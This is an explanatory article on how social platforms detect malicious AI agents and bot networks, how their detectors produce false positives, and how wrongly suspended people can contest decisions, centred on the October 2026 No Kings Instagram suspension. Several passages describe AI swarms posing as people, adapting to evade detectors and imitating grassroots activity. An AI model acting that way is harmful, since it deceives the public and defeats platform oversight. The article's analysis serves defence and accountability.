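# Contesting automated defences against malicious AI agents: how wrongly restricted people are found and reinstated

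## What the automated defences do and what it means to contest them

Social media platforms use automated systems to find and shut down malicious AI agents. These are accounts run by AI software, alone or in coordinated groups, that pose as people to deceive or manipulate. The systems also shut down accounts that belong to real people and organisations. Contestability means that an affected person can learn of such a decision, understand its grounds, challenge it before someone who can change it, and get a remedy. In a well-documented case from October 2026, the platform admitted its mistake the same afternoon, but the organisation it had shut out still could not find out what had gone wrong.

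### The No Kings suspension

On Saturday 17 October 2026 the No Kings Coalition, which has organised several rounds of protest against President Donald Trump, held a national day of action to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time Instagram suspended the coalition's account. The page disappeared from public view and its administrators could not log in. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Instagram's owner, Meta, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that it had received no justification and that Meta did not respond to its team for about 90 minutes. The page came back at 3:03 p.m., and Meta admitted in an email that taking it offline had been a mistake. The administrators regained access at 5:41 p.m. according to the letter, or at 5:33 p.m. according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*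 (2026), which also got its time from the coalition. The organisers were therefore unable to use the account for about four hours during the day of action.

Meta then gave two explanations in two days. Shortly after 6 p.m. on the Saturday, its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, wrote that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to the No Kings account. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). On Sunday Stone wrote that Instagram's engineers had instead found that the suspicious activity was reading. He said a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had gone through profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts at roughly four times the normal rate, and its rapid, sequential requests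 looked more like bot traffic than like a person browsing. According to Stone, an automated review about an hour after the suspension found that the account should have stayed up and restored it. The administrators waited longer to regain access.

Business Standard treated the Sunday statement as a clarification of the Saturday one, while Legum treated it as a new story. Legum's reading fits the words better, because heavy posting and heavy reading are different behaviours. The coalition had spent Saturday evening rebutting a charge that Meta dropped the next day. Stone also did not say which Claude tool was involved, who was operating it or what it was doing in connection with the account. The public record does not show whether the organisers were using an AI assistant to follow their own hashtag or somebody else was responsible for the traffic.

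Five Democratic senators put some of the same questions to Zuckerberg in a letter on 22 October, and 14 state attorneys general followed on 26 October. The attorneys general asked whether human reviewers had taken part and whether the same thing had happened to other legitimate election-related accounts, according to the news agency report *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (IANS, 2026). The report also noted that nobody had shown that Meta targeted the group for its politics. Legum lists other recent errors that affected critics of Trump and his circle, including the suspension of Albanian protest groups whose accounts Meta said it had disabled by mistake. The list explains why the organisers were suspicious, but it cannot establish bias because it leaves out any accounts with other politics, or none, that the same systems shut down in the same weeks.

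### The threat that the defences answer

Platforms have good reason to act quickly on behaviour that looks like a machine's. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article by 22 researchers in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect the next generation of influence operations to use malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to the responses of people and platforms. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

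Older botnets, which were networks of fake accounts under one operator's control, worked mainly by repetition. Operators scheduled posts by hand or with rigid scripts, and the volume of posts and reactions pushed the message up the platform's rankings. This took a lot of human labour and was often ineffective. The article's example is the 2016 Twitter campaign of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation: 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout (though the agency may also have wanted simply to spread distrust). Repetition also made botnets easier to detect, because detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a likely coincidence. A swarm whose members write in different voices and post at different hours shows far less of that similarity. It can also test many versions of a message, keep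 the ones that work, and stay inside a community for months.

Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as evidence that AI-supported interference has already begun. The larger harms to democracy they describe are forecasts, which they say depend on how platforms, markets and governments behave.

The article first proposes detectors that continuously scan live traffic for improbable patterns of coordination and are subject to public audits. Platforms would judge how accounts behave and where posts come from, so that no company has to rule on what is true. Simulated swarms would test the detectors before real attackers do. Users could switch on "AI shields" that label posts with a high swarm score and let people hide them. The article also recommends stronger ways of showing that a person stands behind an account,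 a shared observatory where researchers and civil-society groups pool evidence, and rules that stop manipulators from earning money. It gives its strongest warning about its own suggestion that openly labelled defensive AI agents could answer a campaign with counter-messages, since a government could use the same tool to suppress dissent.

The article also proposes that companies be required to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, and that there be processes for dealing with accounts that may have been flagged by mistake. The proposal is only one sentence long and doesn't specify whether companies must tell the account holder or the public, or what the processes would involve.

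Judging accounts by behaviour puts protest movements at particular risk of being wrongly restricted. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to tell from malicious coordination. They also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real mobilisation. If the attackers succeed, a detector sensitive enough to catch the swarms will tend to catch more genuine movements too.

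### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a human account or post that a system wrongly treats as automated or manipulative. A false negative is a malicious agent that the system leaves alone. With a given detector, a platform can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it acts on weaker evidence, for example, it removes more bots but also more people. Where people far outnumber bots, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can restrict many people.

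People who wrongly lose an account usually know at once and can complain, but most readers misled by an undetected swarm never find out. A platform that relied only on complaints would therefore hear a lot about overreach and very little about manipulation, which is one reason to take the platforms' side of the problem seriously.

The No Kings case only partly fits the definition of a false positive. If Stone's Sunday explanation is correct, the detector was right that software was doing the reading, and the mistake was to conclude from this that the account should be removed. Schroeder and colleagues describe a grey area in which people use personal AI tools for harmless purposes, with clear disclosure and without impersonating anyone. More accounts will fall into a similar area as such tools spread. Because their traffic is not human, the owners of these accounts have to show instead that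 a real person or organisation is behind the account and is not deceiving anybody, and they need a reviewer who will consider that question.

### Notice, reasons, a reviewer and a remedy

The definition of contestability has four parts: notice, reasons, a reviewer with the power to change the result, and a remedy. Notice comes first because people cannot challenge a restriction they don't know about. The No Kings organisers could tell that their page had been restricted because it vanished. They were less sure whether other No Kings content had been restricted too. In their letter, they asked why the hashtag #NoKings stopped filling with posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of that afternoon, and whether Meta had limited the reach of No Kings content from other accounts. Hiding or demoting posts without removing them is a visibility restriction, often called a shadow ban, and the only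 evidence available to the people affected may be a drop in views.

The organisers got no reasons while the account was down, and the first ones they got were apparently wrong. Stone's Saturday statement pointed them to their posting record, which had nothing to do with the trigger he named on Sunday. In their letter, they asked which actions had broken which policy and whether Meta would release its enforcement logs, the kind of detail a person needs to answer an accusation.

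Stone credits an automated review with restoring the page, while the No Kings Coalition says Meta restored it only after intense public backlash. Both could be true if the outcry prompted somebody to run the review. In neither version did the organisers put their case to a person with the authority to decide it. In their letter, they ask Meta to guarantee human review within one hour for every automated action on midterm-related content. They got the account back, an email and a public apology, but could not recover the afternoon they had lost.

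They also had public attention, which few users can count on. Three days after the suspension, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026), the body Meta created to review its content decisions from outside, said that Meta's own safeguards should have caught the error, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). They also asked why the account was not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent accounts extra human review before Meta acts against them. In Brazil that same month, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026) reports that the measures Meta listed for the court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta can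 therefore offer fast human review to a very small number of accounts under a court order, but this does not show that it could do so for everyone.

DeFrank (2026), in *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*, reported that on the day of the suspension the coalition demanded that Meta make sure this never happened again "to any account". A less famous account holder can have a much harder time. In early 2025 a reproductive health research centre at Emory University posted on Instagram about the abortion drug mifepristone. Fortune (2025) reported that the centre lost its account in March and appealed unsuccessfully, after which the account was permanently deleted. The centre recovered it after managing to reach someone at Meta, and only then did it become clear that the system had flagged the account as trying to sell or promote something. The flag concerned content,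 not bots, but the case still shows that knowing about a suspension and being able to appeal it can fail to get an account back.

According to the technology site Notebookcheck, people suspended by Meta say their appeals were rejected after a few days, without reference to a particular post and with no way to request another review. In March 2026 Meta promised that people would keep the leading role in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against account suspensions as an example, though it has since handed much of its review work to language models. The users' reports come from people angry enough to speak up, so they are weak evidence of how common the experience is.

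### From the signal to the published statistics

A decision to restrict an account begins with a signal, which is some recorded behaviour such as a burst of reading requests. The system combines signals into a score, an estimate of how likely the account is to be automated or part of a coordinated group. If the score is high enough, the platform imposes a penalty, which may be a suspension, a demand for proof of identity or an unannounced cut in the account's reach. The platform may then send a notice. The account holder can appeal to the platform and, if that fails, can sometimes ask for outside review. Finally, the platform publishes totals of its decisions and reversals, which give most outsiders their only view of how often the system goes wrong.

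Later steps can correct only the errors that reach them. According to Stone, an automatic check restored the No Kings page, so a count of successful appeals might well leave it out. It would also miss a user who gave up after reading a curt rejection.

Attackers can use these steps too. The organisers learned from Stone's Sunday statement what had set off the suspension. Anyone running a malicious tool could learn from the same statement that fast, sequential reading at four times the usual rate attracts attention, and slow the tool down. The operator of a swarm can also file appeals and study which ones succeed. Platforms therefore have a legitimate reason to keep their explanations vague, but they also have a self-serving one, because vague explanations make mistakes harder to prove.

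The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits how vague platforms can be. It requires them to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict an account or its content, to handle complaints, and to publish data on their moderation. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. In the United States, the No Kings organisers put their questions to Meta in an open letter and gave it two days to answer.

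## How a system decides that an account is automated or coordinated

Whether a person can contest a flag depends a good deal on how the system produced it. Someone flagged for exceeding an hourly posting limit can compare the limit with their own posting history, but they can't check a score based on how closely they resemble thousands of strangers. Platforms publish little about their detectors, so most of what outsiders know comes from academic researchers, who work largely with old Twitter data, and from companies that sell bot detection to websites.

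### Rate and timing rules

The simplest detectors count the posts, follows or page requests that come from each account or internet address in a given period, and block or slow down those above a limit. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, gives the example of a site that blocks an address sending ten times as many requests as the others. Meta's second explanation for the No Kings suspension, unusually rapid reading, describes a trigger of this kind.

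Other rules measure regularity. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a detector for bots that run on language models, writes each account's history as a string of letters, using O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and runs the string through an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive strings shrink more, which counts as a sign of automation. A person who only reposts would also show this sign, because their history is one letter repeated.

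These rules tend to catch busy people, such as a fan commenting on every minute of a match or an organiser on the day of a march. They can also be very crude. Wang and colleagues tested an older rule-based detector, BotRuler, which looks at posting frequency and how fast an account adds friends. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, it found practically every bot but also flagged about nine in ten of the people, so its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) was only 52%. Still, a rule has an advantage for the people it flags, because a platform can state it in a sentence and the account holder can check it against a log.

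### Classifiers on account features

A classifier trained on accounts already labelled as human or bot weighs many characteristics of an account at once. The best-documented example is Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes its fourth version.

Botometer fetched an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned the account. From these it calculated more than 1,000 numerical features, such as the length of the screen name and the number of verbs in the tweets. The features fell into six groups: profile, friends, network, timing, content and language, and sentiment.

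The training data came from 14 collections of labelled accounts. Human annotators had judged some of the accounts one by one. Others were bots that declared themselves, fake followers bought from vendors, or celebrities, who served as examples of humans. The software used these accounts to build a random forest, a large set of decision rules that each use a few of the features to classify an account as more like the training bots or the training humans. It then combined these classifications into a score between 0 and 1. Version 4 used a separate forest for each type of bot, plus one for humans, and combined the results.

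The score ranks accounts by how bot-like they are, so an account at 0.7 is more bot-like than one at 0.3, but it does not have a 70% chance of being a bot. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about how common bots are, and Botometer published a second number that included one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, 90% of accounts scoring above 0.96 are bots. A researcher who used 0.96 as the threshold would therefore have a precision of 90%, and one in ten flagged accounts would belong to a person. Yang and colleagues call that 10% a false-positive rate, though the term usually means the share of all human accounts that a system wrongly flags. Whoever uses the score chooses the threshold, according to which errors they can accept.

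The bot detector Botometer reached an AUC of 0.99 on its own labelled data. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues expect lower accuracy on accounts unlike those in the training data. Accounts with little activity gave the tool too little data to assess. Its language features were meaningless for languages other than English, so it offered a separate score without them. The labels are also unreliable, because researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot and even experienced annotators cannot classify some accounts.

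More recent work suggests that such a classifier is more likely to mistake people for bots if their accounts are new, have few followers or keep the default profile design. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained classifiers on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. One used only the account's record: its age, its followers and friends, how complete the profile was, and the structure of its name. It reached an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for a classifier that used only the text of the biography and one sampled post. Combining the two raised the AUC only to 0.981. The bot accounts were on average more than two years younger than the human accounts and had far fewer followers, and 60 per cent of them had kept the default profile design.

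So had 22% of the humans. Somebody who joined last month, follows a few friends and never uploaded a banner fits much of the profile that the model associates with bots. The humans in the data were also unusual, since 46% had a verified badge. A model trained on such a sample may well wrongly flag ordinary newcomers more often than its test score suggests. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling inflates the results of bot benchmarks in general, and that researchers should test their detectors on harmless people who post as often as bots do. It also warns that a model retrained on its own output can learn from its own false positives and suppress legitimate minority voices.

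A flagged person has very little to rebut when no single feature decided the outcome. If asked for a reason, a platform could truthfully say that several hundred small resemblances added up.

### Coordination detection

A classifier that examines accounts one at a time can miss a group whose members each look normal, so coordination detection compares accounts with one another. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure that much later work follows. It assumes that authentic users act more or less independently, so a surprising similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination. The researcher chooses a kind of trace, such as shared links, hashtags, images or reposts, and records which accounts left which traces. The researcher then computes how similar each pair of accounts is, discards pairs with low similarity, and treats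 the remaining clusters as suspected coordinated groups.

An invented example illustrates the arithmetic. Five accounts share links during one week, and the table shows how many times each account shared each page.

| Account | News story | Petition | Rally map | Choir page | Football report | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
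| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two accounts that share a rare page have more in common than two that share a popular one, so each count gets a weight that rises with the page's rarity. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the page. All five accounts shared the news story, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. Three accounts shared the petition and three shared the map, so each of those pages has a weight of 0.98. The pages that only one account shared have a weight of 1.79.

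A's row is now 0.69, 0.98, 0.98 and B's is 0.69, 1.96, 0.98, and the remaining entries in both are zero. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the rows, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products (3.37) divided by the product of the rows' lengths (1.55 × 2.30). This gives 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means nothing in common. A and C score 0.65, and B and C score 0.62. No pair that includes D or E scores above 0.16.

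With a cut-off of 0.5, accounts A, B and C form a cluster that excludes D and E. With a cut-off of 0.7, only A and B remain linked.

If one operator runs A, B and C to push the petition, the method has worked. But the accounts could also belong to three people who got the petition and the map in the same email from the organisers of a march, and the table and every number calculated from it would be the same. If those people had instead shared a band's new video and its ticket page, the cluster would be a fan group. Real studies use far more data, and Silva and colleagues drop accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, but more data does not remove the ambiguity.

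Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 US midterm elections. On the day they illustrate, the largest cluster had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a tweet whenever gun violence killed someone. Software produced the posts, but a person who lets an app post for gun control on their behalf is taking part in a campaign. The researchers could obtain bot scores for three of their case studies, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts scored in the human range. They recommend inspecting each cluster by hand, because the method does not detect whether a group is malicious or automated.

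*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to the 10,782 Twitter accounts that reposted most about the 2019 British general election. Of the seven communities it found, most supported political parties, but one consisted of 101 people campaigning against the loan charge, a retrospective tax. These campaigners were among the most tightly coordinated.

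Methods differ in how much weight they give a single link between accounts. Some of the methods that *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) evaluated label an account as coordinated if it has even one link. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) connects two accounts if any one of five traces links them strongly. This produced 11 clusters with 542 accounts, about 1% of the accounts with any similarity, and the researchers then examined each cluster manually. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a stricter approach that removes weak links and then poorly connected accounts, to avoid labelling legitimate users as coordinated.

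A fixed similarity cut-off is also more likely to wrongly flag busy people, because two accounts that share hundreds of popular items will overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling who shared what, while preserving each account's level of activity and each item's popularity, to estimate how much similarity chance alone would produce. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500. In data on a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

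Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine influence operations that platforms had identified. The best had a mean AUC of about 0.75. It separated the accounts of one Venezuelan operation perfectly, but on one Iranian operation it did worse than guessing.

People can act at the same moment simply because they keep similar hours or because a post has just gone viral. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four ways of allowing for such coincidences across 26 operations. The best result was a median F1 of 0.62, for accounts reposting the same posts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged. To get that result, the researchers had to tell the method in advance how many accounts to look for.

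They also found that their search turned up an unusually dense cluster in almost every dataset, whether or not the cluster was the operation. When they pooled seven kinds of action, the clusters consisted mostly of ordinary control accounts. A tight cluster alone is therefore weak justification for a takedown. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), which Iannucci and colleagues cite as a warning, found that earlier studies' evidence for coordination between different states' operations disappeared once ordinary accounts were added for comparison.

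These statistical tests can clear people who resemble each other by accident, but not the three marchers in the example, who really are acting together. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate, and that researchers have been much more successful at detecting coordination than at telling whether it is authentic.

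Hristakieva and colleagues tried to separate harmful from harmless coordination by adding a classifier that scores text for propaganda. The loan-charge campaigners and a group protesting about women's pensions came out as harmless. But a community of 2,258 people who favoured tactical voting against the Conservatives showed signs of harmful behaviour, which suggests that the classifier responds to heated partisanship as well as to manipulation. The method also requires judging what people say, which behavioural detection was meant to avoid.

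Coordination detection gives an individual less basis for an appeal than any other method. The evidence against them is largely what other accounts did, and they may never have heard of those accounts.

### Shared addresses and device signals

The internet address that comes with every request to a website is no longer a rough stand-in for a person or a household, though security systems have long treated it as one. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare explain that internet providers are short of addresses and now put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single one. If one of those customers misbehaves, blocking the address blocks all of them. These customers usually don't know that they share an address, unlike people who use a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a shared server.

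Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that was 98% accurate at recognising addresses shared by many people, and checked how websites treated them. Cloudflare's bot detector labelled an average of 7% of requests from shared addresses as automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses, though the medians were almost the same. Yet websites that use Cloudflare limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often. This is probably because the combined traffic of many people looks abusive when it is mistaken for one visitor's.

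Shared IP addresses are a bigger problem outside North America and Europe. Organisations in those two regions received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago, so providers elsewhere have to share more. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia depends on shared addresses, and African providers put the most users behind each one. These findings describe websites in general, and a social platform can also use login data to tell its users apart. A platform that does use addresses can reduce the harm by raising its limits for shared ones. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows ten requests a second per visitor and raises the limit to 100 for an address that several people share.

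Systems also check which browser a device reports, how it sets up a connection, and how its user moves the cursor. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes Precursor, a Cloudflare product that tracks the cursor's acceleration, corrections and rhythm throughout a visit. People who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader (software that reads pages aloud to blind users) may hardly move the cursor. Lee and Elmore give no figures on how Precursor scores them.

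### Classifiers of AI-written text

A text classifier estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. It usually relies on how predictable the words are, because language models tend to pick words that other language models also rate as likely. Wang and colleagues run two such tools, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, over all of an account's posts and summarise the results, for example as an average and as the share of posts above a cut-off. They treat the results only as supporting evidence, because such tools make mistakes and can miss text from newer models.

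The TRACE-Bot paper's own tests support this caution. They used Fox8-23, a dataset of real Twitter bots that posted text from language models, and BotSim-24, a dataset of bots that operated in a simulated network. The table shows how often TRACE-Bot classified accounts correctly when it used all its information and when it used only one kind of information.

| Information used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
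|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Pattern of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using only the text scores, the system misjudged about one account in five. Using only the profile, it did at least as well as with everything combined. This may partly reflect how the data was assembled. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from older research collections, so a classifier could partly be recognising which collection an account belonged to.

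Text classifiers may flag people whose writing is formulaic, and are more likely to flag people who use an AI tool to translate or tidy their posts. Schroeder and colleagues note that personal AI can help people join a debate despite a language barrier or a lack of time. A classifier may correctly detect that a model wrote these people's sentences, but that does not show that their accounts are deceiving anybody.

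### What language-model agents change

Language models remove much of the repetition that older detectors relied on. Wang and colleagues tested 11 earlier detectors on the same two datasets, and several were much less accurate on the simulated agents. One that encodes behaviour as a sequence of symbols fell from 82% accuracy on Fox8-23 to 53% on BotSim-24, and another, LMBot, fell from 90% to 49%. Not every detector declined, and one called CACL stayed within about half a percentage point of TRACE-Bot on both datasets.

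In a simulation, Katyal edited the bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters matched human habits, and the AUC of the text classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When he shifted the measurements directly towards human values, it fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier based on account history was unaffected because he didn't change the history. He acknowledges that patient operators with long-lived or stolen accounts would be a different problem.

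Agents that write differently may still act together. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. Defenders can look for these patterns, but published results probably overstate how well detection methods work, because researchers mostly test them on operations that platforms have already caught. Iannucci and colleagues observe that the accounts in their data made no effort to match ordinary daily rhythms, and suggest that this may reflect what the platforms were able to detect.

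As text becomes less useful for identifying automated accounts, platforms have reason to rely more on account history, which counts against newcomers, and on signs of coordination, which count against people who organise.

### People who act through software

Yang and colleagues define a social bot as an account that software controls at least in part, and stress that many bots are harmless. A charity that schedules a week of posts on Monday morning is running a bot by that definition. Its posts go out on the minute, at hours when nobody is in the office, and a rule based on timing will detect this pattern.

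AI assistants make it common for neither "human" nor "bot" to describe a whole visit. Cloudflare lists a chief executive whose browser summarises the news, an enthusiast who automates the purchase of concert tickets, a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader, and employees whose company routes all their traffic through one gateway. Lee and Elmore report that a single visit often shifts from human to agent and back. For example, a shopper may browse in person and leave the checkout to an assistant.

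Cloudflare concludes that websites should judge visitors by what they do rather than by whether they are human. The company sells the tools for this, but the argument holds up, since a ticket bought by an AI assistant costs the site no more than one bought by hand. Putting it into practice is harder. Large operators such as Google and OpenAI can sign their automated requests cryptographically to identify themselves, but an individual whose assistant reads a few pages would have to give up anonymity to do the same.

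Some of the newer defences would also make a mistake harder to notice. Lee and Elmore announce tools that randomly block suspected bots or let them through, so that an attacker cannot work out the rule. Another option serves unauthorised bots fake prices or stock levels. A person whose assistant set off that defence would receive wrong information without an error message.

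## How often people are mistaken for bots

When bots are rare, a detector can wrongly flag only a small share of people and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. In that case, a reviewer who assumes the detector is usually right will start an appeal from the wrong presumption.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, depends on three quantities. The base rate, π, is the share of all accounts that are bots. The detector catches a share s of the bots and wrongly flags a share f of the people, which is its false-positive rate. Of all accounts, it therefore flags πs that are bots and (1 − π)f that belong to people, so

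precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a platform checks one million accounts with a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people.

| Base rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 142,500 | 17,000 | 89% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |

When 1% of accounts are bots, two out of three flagged accounts belong to people. For 95% of flagged accounts to be bots at that base rate, the platform would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%, or one person in 2,000, without missing any more bots.

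An ordinary user has the same 2% risk of being flagged in every row, but a flag is much weaker evidence of a bot when bots are rare. As a platform removes bots, they make up a smaller share of its accounts, so its later flags become less reliable unless it makes the detector stricter.

Outsiders do not know what share of accounts are bots. In 2022 Twitter put automated accounts at 5% of its monetisable daily users, while Elon Musk, who was buying the company, said the share was far higher (Walsh, *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*). An academic estimate from 2017 was 9–15% of active accounts. Botometer's developers used the top of that range to turn its scores into probabilities (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023, *Social Bots*). Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object that the estimate came from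 an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked those results by hand.

The chance that an account with a given score is a bot depends heavily on the base rate chosen. A score that means a 90% chance when 15% of accounts are bots means a 73% chance when 5% are bots and 34% when 1% are.

### Tests on accounts of known type

Most independent tests of bot detectors were done before 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its data. They are now out of date, but few later studies have examined false positives as closely.

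For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) used Botometer's third version to collect daily scores for 4,134 Twitter accounts over three months in 2019. They chose easy cases. The people were mostly members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and most of the bots were openly identified as bots. They also added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled and used for training.

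Botometer's AUC on the full set of accounts was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used. People owned 41% of the flagged accounts, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the only people in the sample were German politicians, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts.

These results imply false-positive rates of only about 2.5% and 5.6%. If 5% of accounts had been bots instead of 15%, people would have made up about 70% of the flagged accounts in the full sample.

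Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the cut-off and found one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of the American ones. A platform that rescans accounts every day and acts on the first high score would therefore restrict more people than if it scanned each account only once.

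Rauchfleisch and Kaiser conclude that Botometer worked better on American and English-language accounts. Its AUC was 0.93 for US politicians and 0.77 for German politicians when both groups were tested against the same bots. But language may not explain the whole gap. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, using a cut-off of 0.5. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the AUC for US politicians overstates how well Botometer worked on American accounts in general.

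### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil also tested lists of other known people in 2019. Botometer misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. Errors can therefore be common in particular groups, but these figures don't give a general rate because the researchers chose which groups to test.

Gallwitz and Kreil's better evidence comes from inspecting accounts that the tool flagged in real debates. One study reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil couldn't get that study's data, so they repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same cut-off of 0.76. This time the tool classified 51.8% of the followers as bots.

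The researchers sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109. They examined the timing of each account's posts, the apps that sent them and its conversations with other users, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help in 2017 and never got an answer. Others had been silent for months or years, or belonged to people who had let a mobile game tweet their progress.

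Gallwitz and Kreil took a second sample from a study of vaccine debates, whose researchers shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots, out of 5.1 million accounts. They selected every 1,500th account on the list, or 132 accounts, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 showed no sign of automation. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting job openings in science. The people on the list included a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Kampala and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two users were listed because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations while seeking a blood donor for a dog.

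The precision in this sample was about 4%, even counting harmless automated accounts as bots. Bots may have been more common among the deleted accounts, but even if all 11 were bots, 88% of the original sample would have been human. Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that the vaccine study counted about 190,000 people as bots. That is less than 4% of the accounts it examined, so precision could be this low without a high false-positive rate.

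Other manual checks also suggest that detectors mistake people for bots. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the debate about face masks in which researchers inspected 500 randomly chosen users and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29 of them. For *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, researchers inspected all 272 accounts in their sample that scored above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. The sample included very active users, whom detectors are likely to confuse with bots.

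A tool can give a plausible total while flagging the wrong accounts. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) compared two tools, Botometer and Bot Sentinel, and took their similar totals as a sign that Botometer had measured the share of bots accurately. Botometer classified about 25% of the accounts as bots and Bot Sentinel about 27%. But they agreed on only 62% of individual accounts, the same rate that would be expected if each had flagged its share at random. Bot Sentinel looks for inappropriate behaviour more broadly, so the disagreement doesn't show which tool was wrong, but it does show that similar totals aren't evidence that either tool flagged the right people.

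### Why the benchmark scores were so high

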